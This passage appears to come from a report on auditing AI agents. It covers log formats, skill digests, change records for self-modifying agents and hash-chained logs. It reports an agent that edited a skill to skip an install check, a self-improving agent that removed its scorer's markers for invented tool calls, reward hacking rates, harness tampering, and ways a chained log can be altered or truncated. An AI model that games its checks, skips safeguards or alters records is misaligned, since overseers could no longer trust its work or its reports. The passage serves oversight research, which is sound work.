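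The test used 900 trajectories, 300 from each of three existing benchmarks. In SHADE-Arena, agents did office work such as email and bookings, and half of them also completed a hidden side task. In τ-bench, they served airline and shop customers. In τ²-bench, they helped a phone company's customers, who could use tools themselves. The test used three types of rule. The first forbade a single action, such as deleting a file. The second stated the same ban in plain words without naming the tool. The third combined several facts, for example by forbidding email to anyone the user had not mentioned. Scripts computed the correct answers from the tool results.

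Nagarajan and colleagues tested a narrative ledger, which was a prose account of about 1,100 tokens, and a structured ledger, which had seven fixed sections. They compared these with the same model reading the full trajectory, a larger model reading it, and a list of tool calls extracted by a script. The table gives the results for the combined rules on SHADE-Arena. The score is the chance that a run that broke the rule looked more suspicious than one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

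| What the reading model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Narrative ledger | 0.777 |
| Full trajectory, larger model (31 billion parameters) | 0.713 |
| Full trajectory, same model | 0.706 |
| Structured ledger | 0.705 |
| List extracted by script | 0.624 |

A model reading the narrative ledger matched or beat the same model reading the full trajectory on all eight groups of rules, and its lead was statistically significant on four. Checking one SHADE-Arena trajectory against eight rules took 45,000–50,000 tokens, including writing the ledger, compared with 240,000 for rereading the trajectory each time. The accuracy gain is less certain than the token savings, because most of the lead in the table comes from one rule about unmentioned recipients, and the difference was no longer significant when the model reading the full trajectory first had to list the relevant actions.

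In an experiment on keeping better records, a narrative ledger beat a structured one because the structured ledger's writer left out details. In a check of 611 actions, the narrative ledger kept the recipient, amount or file together with the action 71% of the time, compared with 30% for the structured ledger. In one case, the structured ledger combined ten purchases into one line and omitted the amount that the rule depended on. A structured format is therefore of little use if its writer can leave out such details. On τ-bench, where the script could read the arguments of tool calls directly, it beat every ledger on rules about single actions. It was close to guessing on the combined rules there because its list did not include what the user had asked for.

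The ledgers failed in two situations that matter when choosing a format. On 159 further trajectories of agents operating a computer, the narrative ledger scored 0.770, against 0.896 for the full text, because the evidence was in long file contents and command outputs. On τ²-bench, the ledgers often didn't identify whether the agent or the customer had acted. For example, one rule prohibited the agent from turning on roaming. In 14 runs where the agent complied, the customer changed the roaming setting, and the ledger recorded the change without identifying who made it. The model reading the ledgers wrongly flagged 12 of these runs, while the larger model, which read the full text, flagged none.

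The experiment also lost data in conversion. The τ-bench logs keep tool calls in a separate field, which the program that turned the logs into text ignored. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's calls survived because it had also written them in its ordinary replies, but GPT-4o's trajectories, half of the τ-bench set, showed results with no calls before them. The ledger writers and the models that read full trajectories all worked from this text, so the comparison between them is still fair, though both would probably have scored higher with the calls in place. The script read the original field, and Nagarajan and colleagues warn that its scores are not directly comparable with the others.

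Most τ-bench trajectories use the same identifier for more than one tool call, so the labelling script paired some calls with the wrong results. The error was found during a check of the answers, and correcting it raised the number of runs counted as breaking a spending rule from 64 to 79. A format that required a unique identifier for each call would have prevented the error.

### Can AI models simply read any format?

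One objection to a standard is that AI models can read any log, so developers could hand over their native files and let the auditor's model interpret them. This objection has become much stronger. In the OpenAI investigation, AI agents did most of the reading without a shared format. Models can also write format converters. Supporting one more agent framework takes substantial engineering time, but OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which a team of agents does much of the work and engineers review it.

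The objection is mostly right about syntax. A good model will treat `session_id` and `gen_ai.conversation.id` as the same sort of thing, so a committee that spent a year choosing between them would waste its time. Common names still help with simple questions that an ordinary script can answer. A script gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run, and on τ-bench a script did best at reading single actions.

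But no reader can recover a field that nobody recorded. The missing GPT-4o calls were still in the τ-bench logs, so a better conversion could bring them back. The SHADE-Arena logs never stored the arguments of tool calls, so even a more capable model could not recover them. Similarly, no model could work out from the default spans of S2 which file the agent had read.

The reply doesn't always hold, because another part of the log sometimes repeats the missing information. Scripts could still label the SHADE-Arena runs because much of the content of the arguments also appears in the tool results, and OpenAI's investigators could estimate most of the missing times for the same reason. But in both cases the information survived by accident. A model may also fill a gap with something plausible but wrong, which marking the field "not recorded" would at least discourage.

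### A practical choice

A standards group could accept the objection about syntax and concentrate on the list of required information. Such groups usually do this by writing a profile, a short set of extra rules that makes some of an existing format's optional fields compulsory. Developers could then keep their current format, as long as it includes everything on the list.

For records that go to outside auditors, ATIF looks like the best base. It includes the text and tool arguments by default, and converters already exist for several of the most popular coding agents. A profile would have to require the session identifier, the model, the time of each action and a unique identifier for each call. It would also need a standard way to write "not recorded" and a digest of the native log, so that an auditor could request the original and confirm that it was the right one. The main drawback is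 that Harbor designed ATIF for testing and training agents, and its priorities may diverge from an auditor's.

A company that already monitors its agents with OpenTelemetry might reasonably prefer to turn on content recording, keep the records in storage it controls, and export from there. It would get reliable timestamps and an exact copy of what the model saw, but it would have to keep up with changing field names.

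The IETF draft by Birkholz and colleagues is harder to recommend while it is expired, although its required fields are well chosen apart from the lack of times. Its optional field for the name and version of the tool that wrote the record, separate from those of the agent, is worth copying into any profile. If someone later discovers that a converter was dropping tool calls, an auditor can use this field to tell which files it damaged.

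## Identifying the skills an agent used

In the example, the trajectory of S2 shows that the agent read a file named `skills/release/SKILL.md`. The auditor still has to find out which version of the file the agent read, where it came from, and which other sessions read the same text. The skill format that most agents now use does little to help.

### The Agent Skills format

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a skill's folder to contain a SKILL.md file and allows scripts, reference documents and other files such as templates. SKILL.md begins with a header of named fields, followed by the instructions as free text.

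| Header field | Required? | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | Yes | Up to 64 lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, matching the folder's name |
| `description` | Yes | What the skill does and when to use it |
| `license` | No | The licence, or the file that contains it |
| `compatibility` | No | Requirements, such as a particular product or internet access |
| `metadata` | No | Any other names and values |
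| `allowed-tools` | No | Tools the agent may run without asking first (experimental) |

The header has no field for a digest or a version. An author can put a version number under `metadata`, as one of the specification's examples does, but nothing makes the author update it. The programmer Simon Willison called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" when it came out, citing the `metadata` field as an example (*Agent Skills*, 2025).

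Agents load skills in three stages, so a log entry that a session "used" a skill is ambiguous. The agent may have seen only the name and description, loaded all of SKILL.md, or also opened the skill's other files or run its scripts.

Anthropic gave the Agent Skills standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, on 22 October 2026. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain it as individuals. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) counts more than 70 platforms that support the format, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and 1 million published skills. The specification has had no version number so far, according to KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026), but Anthropic has proposed numbered releases and a formal process for changing it. Those numbers would identify versions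 of the format, so an auditor couldn't use them to identify the version of a skill.

The same skill text can behave differently in different products because tools and permissions remain specific to the host, as Griffiths explains in *Build once, run on any agent* (2026). The auditor therefore also needs to know which harness loaded the skill and what that harness allowed. The `allowed-tools` field is a poor substitute for this information because it removes confirmation prompts but doesn't stop the agent from using other tools (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, *Beyond Maliciousness*, 2026).

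### Why a name is not enough

This is how the "release" skill looks before Monday's edit and when S2 loads it. The digests are invented and shortened.

| | Monday, before the edit | Wednesday, in S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | release | release |
| Version in `metadata` | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Instruction about the install check | None | "Skip the install check." |
| Digest of the folder | 3f9a… | b71c… |

Only the last two rows differ, and a log that records the name and version would miss both.

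Edits like this are common. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the histories of 3,159 skills that had changed at least once, about 40% of the files sampled. The median gap between versions was under three days. Of the 2,608 skills whose first and last versions differed, 55% had gained or lost a rule or a step in a procedure. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 84,200 skills and found that 83.1% of changes came within a week of the previous one. It included only skills with more than three commits, so this figure describes skills that people actively maintain. Many other skills never change, but an auditor can't tell from a skill's name which kind a session loaded.

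The edits also affect what agents do. Wang and colleagues took rules that developers had added to real skills, wrote requests that each rule applied to, and gave models either the old or the new skill text. The new text raised the share of single answers that followed the rule by an average of 41 percentage points across 16 models. In a sandbox with 80 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the required action 62% of the time with the old skill and 81% with the new one. The effect was smaller for some agents when they had to decide whether to load the skill, as they normally do. Even so, an auditor who reads the wrong version of a skill could misjudge why an agent acted as it did.

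A skill's name can also change. One skill in the study by Wang and colleagues went from "NoteOrganizer" to "note-organizer", so a search for either name would find only part of its history. Copies of a skill can also share a name. GWU OSPO's *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026) describes a scientific writing skill with more than a hundred forks, which are copies that other people can develop separately. One fork has a file explaining what its author changed, but the format doesn't require this.

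A web address isn't a reliable identifier either. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found 121 marketplace skills that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories. An attacker could have registered the old owners' account names, recreated the repositories and served different files from the same addresses. The researchers reserved the names to prevent this.

### What a trajectory should record

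A harness could settle which text the agent loaded by writing an entry like this one:

```json
{"event": "skill_loaded", "session_id": "S2", "time": "2026-12-02T10:15:04Z",
 "name": "release", "version": "1.0",
 "source": "project repository, commit 8c1e...",
 "folder_digest": "sha256:b71c...",
 "files_read": [{"path": "SKILL.md", "digest": "sha256:e05d..."}],
 "scripts_run": []}
```

The folder's digest has to cover every file, because someone could change a script without changing SKILL.md. One workable rule is to compute a digest for each file, list the files' paths and digests in alphabetical order, and compute the digest of that list. Harnesses would have to agree on details such as how to treat hidden files and line endings, or they would produce different digests for the same skill. If a harness shortens SKILL.md or fills in placeholders while loading it, the entry also needs a digest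 of the text the model received.

The auditor can look for the skill at its source, which could be a repository, a registry or the session in which an agent wrote it. But the original may be gone. When Holzbauer and colleagues tried to download skills from marketplace listings, 21,800 were no longer in the repositories the listings pointed to. Nobody can recover a skill's text from its digest, so the company also has to keep a copy of each version its agents load. This takes little space, because sessions that load the same version can share one copy.

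An agent may load a skill, edit it and load it again in the same session. Each load therefore needs its own entry, with a digest of the skill computed at that moment rather than at startup.

An empty list of scripts should mean that none ran. If the harness doesn't track scripts, the list should be marked "not recorded" instead. For each script that ran, the entry should give its digest and the versions of any packages it downloaded. Pandey and colleagues found that 99% of the 2,871 skills that declared outside dependencies left at least one without a fixed version. Such a skill can later behave differently even though its digest is the same.

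The auditor could compute the digest of SKILL.md without the harness's help if the trajectory already contains the file's full text, as in the ATIF version of S2. Recording digests is still useful because OpenTelemetry's default settings leave the text out, and the text of SKILL.md doesn't show whether the skill's scripts have changed. Digests also make searching easier. The company can find every session that loaded Monday's edit by searching its logs for b71c, and it can give an outsider the list of matching sessions without handing over the trajectories.

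### What scans of public skills can tell an auditor

Several large studies from 2026 suggest that an auditor short of time should not rely on a security scanner's approval instead of reading the skill.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) covers an early sample from December 2025, and *SkillProbe* (2026) summarises the main result from that study. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) ran suspicious skills in a sandbox to see what they did. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), who work for NVIDIA and the foundation behind the ClawHub registry, compared three scanners on the registry's skills. NVIDIA makes one of the scanners.

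| Study | Skills collected | How the researchers looked for problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | Fixed rules and an AI model | 26.1% had a vulnerability |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Fixed rules, then running 4,287 suspicious skills | 157 confirmed malicious |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 | Marketplace scanners and their own | 3.8% to 41.9% flagged, depending on the scanner |
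| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | Three scanners | 52.8% flagged by at least one, 0.69% by all three |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | An AI model, then a sandbox run | 5.4% malicious or suspicious, 49% risky |

The results vary so much partly because the studies count different things. A skill with a careless script has a vulnerability, and one that can read passwords and use the internet is risky, but neither is necessarily malicious. Even the 5.4% includes many openly published hacking tools, which made up about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat.

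Most warnings also seem to be false alarms. *Do Not Mention This to the User* reports that at most 1.1% of one scanner's warnings were correct, even if it caught every malicious skill. The scanner flagged harmless programming commands and fake passwords in test files. The maintainers of one library describe a similar problem in *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), where scanners flag a skill for reading its own access key and contacting its own service.

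Holzbauer and colleagues had an AI model review 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged, comparing each skill with the project around it. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. The true share could be higher, because the model was given at most three code files from each project, and an attacker could build a respectable project around a malicious skill. However, two reviewers checked 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged all of them harmless.

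Scanners miss malicious skills too. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), the same scanner raised no false alarms on 13 harmless skills but caught only 10 of 65 malicious ones. The two tests used different skills and possibly different thresholds, so neither result is strong evidence of how the scanner would do elsewhere. When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills with the same system, the verdict stayed the same only 84% of the time.

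A scan result is therefore useful only as a reason to look more closely, and it should include the skill's digest and the scanner's version. The edited "release" skill would probably pass a scan, because its advice to skip a check is bad for this package but isn't malware, and a scanner couldn't detect that the check mattered.

### Three ways to keep track of skills

The first approach is to distribute skills as signed packages through a registry. A signature shows who published a version and that nobody has altered it since. ClawHub stores its own copies of skills, which protects it from the abandoned-repository problem. However, Koc and colleagues' June study described signing there as proposed but not yet in place. Signing would do little to identify the "release" skill, because the company never published it. It also wouldn't show which sessions loaded a package, or whether an agent had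 edited its copy after installation.

The second is an inventory of the agent's parts, modelled on the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components that some governments and customers already ask for. The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have added entries for AI models and allow digests, so a company could list a skill's files in either one. OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, a draft from a nonprofit that works on software security, extends these formats into an "agent bill of materials" that can be updated while the agent runs, for instance when the agent finds a new tool for reading PDFs. But the draft's examples identify models and tools only by name and version and don't include skills, so an inventory in that form would be the same before and after Monday's edit. Even a good inventory lists what the agent had available, which may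 be much more than it used.

The third is the digest in each run's log. Of the three, only this one would reliably connect S2 to the edited text, but it doesn't identify the author or show whether anyone reviewed the skill.

| Situation | Signed package | Inventory | Digest in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published skill, never edited | Publisher and version | Listed, if it covers skills | Exact files |
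| Installed skill edited locally | Missed, unless the harness rechecks the signature | Missed, unless it has current digests | Recorded |
| Skill the agent writes and loads during the run | Missed | Recorded only with live updates | Recorded |
| Instructions the agent writes and follows without loading them as a skill | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Script downloads a newer version of a package | Missed | Recorded only if it lists installed packages | Missed, unless the log gives package versions |

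Skills written during a run are the hardest to track. Suppose an agent writes a skill at 10:05, loads it at 10:15 and deletes it at 10:30. The log would have the skill's digest, but the text would be lost unless the harness had saved a copy when the agent loaded it. The agent might also use the skill without loading it, because the text it has just written is already in its context. The auditor would then have to find the instructions in the tool call that created the file. The log would also miss a skill if the agent read SKILL.md with an ordinary file command and the harness logged only skills loaded through its own skill tool. The harness could prevent this by logging any read from a skills folder as a skill load.

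A company could start with digests, since a harness can compute them without a registry or a new SBOM format. Registries and inventories could then use the same digests, so an auditor could trace b71c in the log of S2 to a publisher's signature, if there is one. For that to work across companies, everyone has to compute a folder's digest the same way. The new maintainers of Agent Skills could include a rule for this in the first numbered release.

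## Recording the changes an agent makes to itself

The digest b71c in S2's log identifies the text the agent followed on Wednesday, but not who added the line about the install check, why they added it, or whether anyone agreed. A change record holds this information, which an auditor may also need for changes to the agent's memory, instructions, code and model.

### What can change

The table sorts changes by the part of the agent they affect. Weights are the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, that training adjusts. The frequencies are rough, except the one for skills, which comes from *Agent Skill Evolution*.

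| What changes | How often | Can a reader compare versions line by line? | Who usually approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Many times a day, sometimes every minute | Yes, if it consists of text notes | Nobody, or the user |
| Instructions | Every few days or weeks | Yes | The developer or user who maintains them |
| Skills | Median gap under three days, among skills that changed at all | Yes, including scripts | Whoever reviews the project's code, if anyone does |
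| Harness code | With each release, or in every round of a self-improvement experiment | Yes, but the changes can be long | The developer's engineers, or a test score |
| Model weights | Every few weeks or months | No | The model's developer |

Some systems have more careful rules for approval. *EvoAgent* (2026) describes an agent that updates a user's profile with facts the user has stated, but asks before applying a correction it inferred from several conversations. Agents can't write skills directly, and the system rejects an update if the skill has changed since the agent proposed it. The system also keeps one previous version of each skill so the user can undo a change, but an auditor would need more. If the "release" skill worked this way, one more edit on Thursday would have erased the text from before Monday.

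A program can also approve changes. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), the agent writes a new rule for its own behaviour, and the harness keeps the rule for later sessions only if it passes a test. The harness then stores the evidence for its decision. A change record for such a system should identify the version of the test, since more rules would pass a weaker test.

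The categories can overlap. In *Capability-Driven Self-Evolution of Agent Memory* (2026), a model revises the program that decides what an agent remembers. In one example, the model replaces an instruction to extract "the key information" from a text with one to extract "distinct facts, updates, and preferences". A one-line edit like this affects every memory the agent forms afterwards, so it should count as a change to the harness.

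An agent's harness can even change during a task. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while fixing software. A log that records the harness version only at the start of the session would then be out of date by the end.

### A change record for Monday's edit

This record is an illustration. The values are invented, and the field names don't come from an existing standard.

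```json
{"change_id": "chg-17", "time": "2026-11-30T15:42:10Z",
 "target": "skill: release",
 "old_digest": "sha256:3f9a...", "new_digest": "sha256:b71c...",
 "difference": "+ Skip the install check.",
 "proposed_by": "agent",
 "prompted_by": {"session_id": "S1", "tool_call_id": "c38"},
 "reason": "The install check times out and blocks the release.",
 "tests": [
   {"name": "unit tests", "before": "211 of 212", "after": "212 of 212"},
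   {"name": "release rehearsal", "before": "not run", "after": "not run"}],
 "approved_by": "maintainer, with the rest of commit 8c1e...",
 "return_to": "sha256:3f9a..."}
```

To check that the difference is complete, a reader applies it to the old version, computes the digest of the result and compares it with the new version's digest. If the record listed one harmless line but left out another change, the digests would not match.

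The record explicitly identifies the session and the tool call because timing is a poor way to tell which sessions are connected, as Khan and K S found.

The unit test scores improved only because S1 also fixed a failing test. Someone comparing the scores before and after the commit might conclude that the skill edit had helped. The rehearsal could have caught the problem, but nobody ran it. The risk of crediting the wrong change is a good reason to record each change separately, even when several share a commit.

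The approver's entry records that the maintainer accepted the whole commit. No field can show whether the maintainer read more than the test fix, but an auditor would at least know whom to ask. The harness would have to add this entry later, because the commit did not exist when the agent made the edit.

The version to return to is usually the previous one, or an earlier one if that was also faulty.

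On Friday the auditor could trace the fault like this:

1. A signed statement about the faulty package names S2 as the session that published it.
2. The log of S2 shows that the agent loaded the "release" skill with digest b71c.
3. A search for b71c among the new digests in the change records finds chg-17.
4. That record leads to tool call c38 in S1, where the transcript shows the install check timing out shortly before the edit.
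5. A search of the session logs for b71c finds the other sessions that loaded the edited skill, and therefore other packages that may be faulty.

This gives the auditor a likely cause but doesn't prove it, since the package might have been faulty for another reason. The auditor could rerun S2 from the point where it loaded the skill, several times with the old text and several times with the new. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes an architecture that would make this easier. Changes to the agent's rules are entries in its log, so a developer can copy a run just before a change, apply the change to the copy and compare the outcomes. However, the paper doesn't report building or measuring a self-improving agent.

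### Formats proposed in 2026

*HarnessCompass* (2026) defines a format called a change manifest for recording the edits one agent makes to improve another agent's harness. Each entry gives the edit's identifier, its type, the files it affects, the reason for it and the kind of failure it addresses. It also lists the tasks the edit should fix and those it puts at risk. In the next round, the system compares the scores with the manifest to decide which edits to undo.

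Those predictions are worth copying because an agent that has to list what an edit might break is less able to explain away a bad result later. For Monday's edit, the obvious entry would have been "installing the package". The manifest has no fields for digests or an approver. It is mainly for use in the next round of the same experiment, where the files are already available, but an outsider would need both fields.

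*Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness that records the trigger and intended effect of each edit to the agent's notes, memories, skills and descriptions of helper agents. The harness keeps earlier versions so the agent can go back to them. It applies edits only between turns, so a log can record a single version for each turn.

The most detailed proposal is Agentic Process Evidence, by Kainan and Hershman. It connects agent sessions to what they produced, in the following steps:

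1. **Capture.** A collector outside the agent's reach writes a log of each session. It can receive events from the harness, read the harness's own transcript, or sit between the agent and its tools and record what passes through.
2. **Storage.** The collector uploads the logs to a registry, which never replaces a stored file with a changed one.
3. **Signing.** When someone makes a commit, the collector writes and signs a statement about it. The statement identifies the commit by digest, cites each session log by address and digest, and names the harness and an accountable owner. It can also list the models, tools and reviewers, and the documents the agent worked from.
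4. **Checking.** Before the code moves on, a separate program checks that an authorised signer signed the statement, that it is about this commit, and that every log still matches its digest. If the statement is missing, the program blocks the commit.

The statement uses in-toto, an existing format for attesting to how software was produced. A company can add a second attestation, in which an AI model or another evaluator reads the logs and reports whether the agents followed the company's policies. If the company later has to delete a log, for instance because it contains personal data, the signed statement still shows that the session took place.

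For Monday's commit, the statement would cite the log of S1. A second statement, about the package, could cite S2 and list the "release" skill among the agent's documents, with digest b71c. But that list and the field for the commit the work started from are both optional. The statements have no fields for test results before and after, or for the version to return to. A company could put a change record like chg-17 in the section for custom data, where the signature would cover it.

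Kainan and Hershman describe these components but report no results from running them, so readers can't tell from the paper how often a collector would miss a session or the check would block a legitimate release. The sample logs are also invented. In one, an agent has just written code to a file, but the digest shown for that file is the SHA-256 digest of an empty file. This mismatch is harmless in an illustration, but it would be a warning sign in a real log.

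### What lineages have revealed

Self-improving agent systems show what change records can reveal, because they keep and test many versions of an agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that started with a single coding agent, built on a model that stayed fixed. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive, had it study its own test logs and rewrite part of its code, and then tested the result. The archive links each version to its parent, so a reader can trace the chain of versions that led to any one agent. It leaves out versions that didn't run or could no longer edit code. This makes sense when searching for better agents, but an auditor might want to see the failures too.

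*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended this system by letting the agent also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also kept an archive. Some of its edits still drew on a single failed run, but others drew on a comparison of stored trajectories, either from different tasks or from different lineages. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which rewrites an agent that does AI research. AIDE² was developed separately from these systems and builds on an earlier agent called AIDE. In the table, SWE-bench is a set of real bug fixes from software projects, and Polyglot is a set of coding exercises in several languages.

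| System | Versions | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 generated | 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench |
| Hyperagents | 80 in each of five coding runs | 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 24 self-edits | 50.8% to 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks |
| AIDE² | 100, with seven rewrites accepted | 0.703 to 0.778 on its own set of research tasks |

The gains are not comparable because the models, tasks and starting agents differ. Still, the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that developers have their own reasons to keep good records. Their system reached only 74.6% on the same Polyglot tasks without comparisons between lineages, and 79.7% without comparisons between tasks. They could do only a few repeat runs, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

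Looking back through lineages has also exposed faults. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for no longer reporting tool calls that had never happened. One version got a perfect score after only two edits. Its code showed that the agent had removed the markers the scoring program used to detect invented calls, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. Comments in the new code describe the edit as a move to a structured format. A change record with only the agent's stated reason would not have revealed the removal, which was visible in the difference between the versions.

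The agents in *Hyperagents* began keeping a kind of change record without being told to. One agent, which predicted whether conferences would accept research papers, noted that version 66 was right only 52% of the time, compared with 61% for version 64. It blamed an overcorrection in version 65. With about 100 papers, chance could explain part of the drop in accuracy. But chance can't explain why the share of papers it predicted would be accepted also jumped from 53% to 94%, so the diagnosis was probably right.

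A lineage may show that an agent's behaviour changed without showing which edit caused the change. Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the intended job. The rate fell from 55% in the original agent to 39% after five accepted rewrites and 32% after all seven. They reported rates for only those three versions and say they cannot tell from the data which rewrites were responsible. Someone could still test the stored intermediate versions one by one, though 38 test cases would be too few to detect small effects.

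The final AIDE² agent also contained a patch to one task's scoring script, which had marked every test case as failed whenever one did. Srikanth and colleagues reasonably regard this as a repair. But an agent that edits the program that scores it could also be cheating, and either way the scores from before and after the patch don't measure quite the same thing. A change record should therefore identify the version of the test as well as the result. *Evo-Bench* (2026) reduces this problem by giving each test run a read-only copy of the harness and removing the answers and scoring fields from the task.

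The largest retrospective check is *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026), which used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to search the published records of several systems for edits that undermined how versions were run, scored, selected or recorded. The model flagged at least one such edit in 63.1% of rounds in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 73.6% in *Hyperagents*. The final best agents had an average of 3.5 faults in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in *Hyperagents*, including some that had persisted for dozens of rounds since the first ten.

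These rates may be too high. In a test with planted faults, the auditing model found 74.9% of the faults but also flagged 6.3% of harmless edits. A real round can contain many edits, and each could set off a false alarm. The definition also ignores intent, so the results don't contradict Zhang and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that they had found no evidence of malicious behaviour. Wang and colleagues could run this check only because the earlier teams had published their edits.

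For another system, ADAS, the model flagged 84.6% of rounds, but the published records did not link each version to its parent, so Wang and colleagues couldn't tell which faults had reached the final agent. The old digest in a change record provides this link.

### Which changes are worth recording

An agent that writes to its memory every minute could produce hundreds of change records a day, and nobody would read most of them. Car manufacturers have a similar problem with software updates. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, lets a manufacturer assign an identification number to all the software relevant to a particular safety approval, such as the one for steering. The manufacturer has to change the number only when an update requires the approval to be extended or replaced. Inspectors can read the number from the car through a standard connection. The manufacturer must also keep a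 register of the software versions each number covers, before and after every update, with digests or similar data for checking them.

A company could give its agents a similar number, covering the model, harness, skills and permissions that it tested together. A customer could then check one number to learn whether the agent in use was still the one tested. It is hard to decide which changes should require a new number. An approval authority supervises a car manufacturer's decision, but the agent in the example might well have classified its own edit as a minor fix. It would be safer to decide by where the edit is made, so that any edit to a skill, instruction, permission or test requires a new number, however small the agent says it is.

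Changes to memory can have a simpler record. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent whose only memory of its sessions is a log. The log is append-only, meaning the harness can add entries but can't alter old ones. The harness uses the log each time to work out what the model sees. If the agent takes something back, a new entry cancels the old one, which stays in the log. An auditor could recover the agent's memory as it was at any moment by replaying the log up to that point. With a log like this, a company wouldn't need to record a reason, a test result and an approver for every memory.

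A full change record still makes sense when a memory will affect other sessions or users, or when it tells the agent how to behave. Prime Agent already stores facts separately from behavioural notes, and keeps an entry within one session unless someone asks to make it global. But facts can also change behaviour. If the agent had remembered that "the install check always times out on this project", it might have skipped the check on Wednesday without any change to the skill. The company therefore also has to keep the full memory log for at least as long as it keeps the change records.

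### Weight updates

When a developer retrains a model, the difference between the old and new weights is billions of small numbers, and nobody can tell from them how the model's behavior has changed. The self-improving agents in the table all kept their model's weights fixed, so they provide no example of how to record weight changes.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces this problem with medical devices that use AI, because a manufacturer may want to retrain the model after the device is on sale. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain and test the model. If an update follows the plan, the manufacturer doesn't have to apply for approval again. The FDA judges the method and the required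 test results, so it doesn't need a readable comparison of the old and new weights.

A change record for weights could work the same way. It would contain digests of the old and new weights, and of the training data, code and settings. In place of a readable difference, it would give both models' results on the same tests and their answers to a fixed set of prompts. This comparison can show only differences that the tests and prompts cover. Repeating the training is also an unreliable check, because large training runs rarely produce exactly the same weights twice. The developer therefore has to keep the old weights, both to return to them and to run new tests on them later.

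Plans approved in advance could be useful for skills too. A company might let its agent add steps to a skill freely but require a person's approval before it removes or skips a check. Monday's edit would then have needed approval separately from the test fix. Such plans work only for changes that someone can foresee, and changes are easier to foresee for a device with one medical purpose than for an agent that can rewrite most of its own instructions.

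The record also needs to identify the sessions in the training data, because changes can pass from skills into weights. According to its description, Prime Agent's trajectories provide training data for later models. If a developer trained a new model on S2, in which the agent skipped the install check and the release appeared to succeed, the model might learn to skip such checks on its own. Restoring the old skill would not correct this behavior, and an auditor could trace it to S2 only if the training record listed that session.

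## Checking that records are unaltered and complete

To trace the faulty package back to Monday's edit, the auditor relies on logs that the company itself holds. Cryptography is an effective, low-overhead way to protect those logs from undetected alteration, but it does very little to show that they are complete.

### A hash chain with five entries

A hash chain links the entries of a log by storing, in each one, the digest of the entry before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft logging format for the IETF, gives this formula:

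```text
prev_hash(N) = hex( SHA-256( JCS( record(N-1) ) ) )
```

JCS writes out the previous record in a fixed format, so spacing and field order can't affect the digest. SHA-256 computes the digest, and "hex" writes it as text. The previous record contains its own `prev_hash`, so each digest depends on every entry before it.

Here is a simplified log of S2 as a chain. The digests are invented and shortened.

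| Entry | Content | Digest it stores | Its own digest | Its own digest if someone alters entry 3 and repairs the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session starts | None | 4a1e | 4a1e |
| 2 | Agent reads the "release" skill | 4a1e | 9c07 | 9c07 |
| 3 | Agent runs `publish --no-install-check` | 9c07 | d25b | 61f8 |
| 4 | Result: "Published." | d25b | 07ea | c3d9 |
| 5 | Session ends | 07ea | e8b4 | 5f12 |

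Suppose someone hides the skipped check by changing the command in entry 3 to plain `publish`. The entry's digest becomes 61f8, but entry 4 still contains the old digest, d25b, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch. The culprit could write 61f8 into entry 4, but that changes entry 4's digest, so entry 5 needs a repair too. A computer can make these repairs in a fraction of a second. The repaired chain is consistent, and the only remaining sign of the change is a final digest of 5f12 instead of e8b4, which can be noticed only if somebody else kept a copy of e8b4.

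Cutting off the last two entries is even easier. The first three still match one another, so the shortened log passes the check, and the session appears to end just as the agent issues the command. Only someone who already has the final digest or knows there were five entries would notice.

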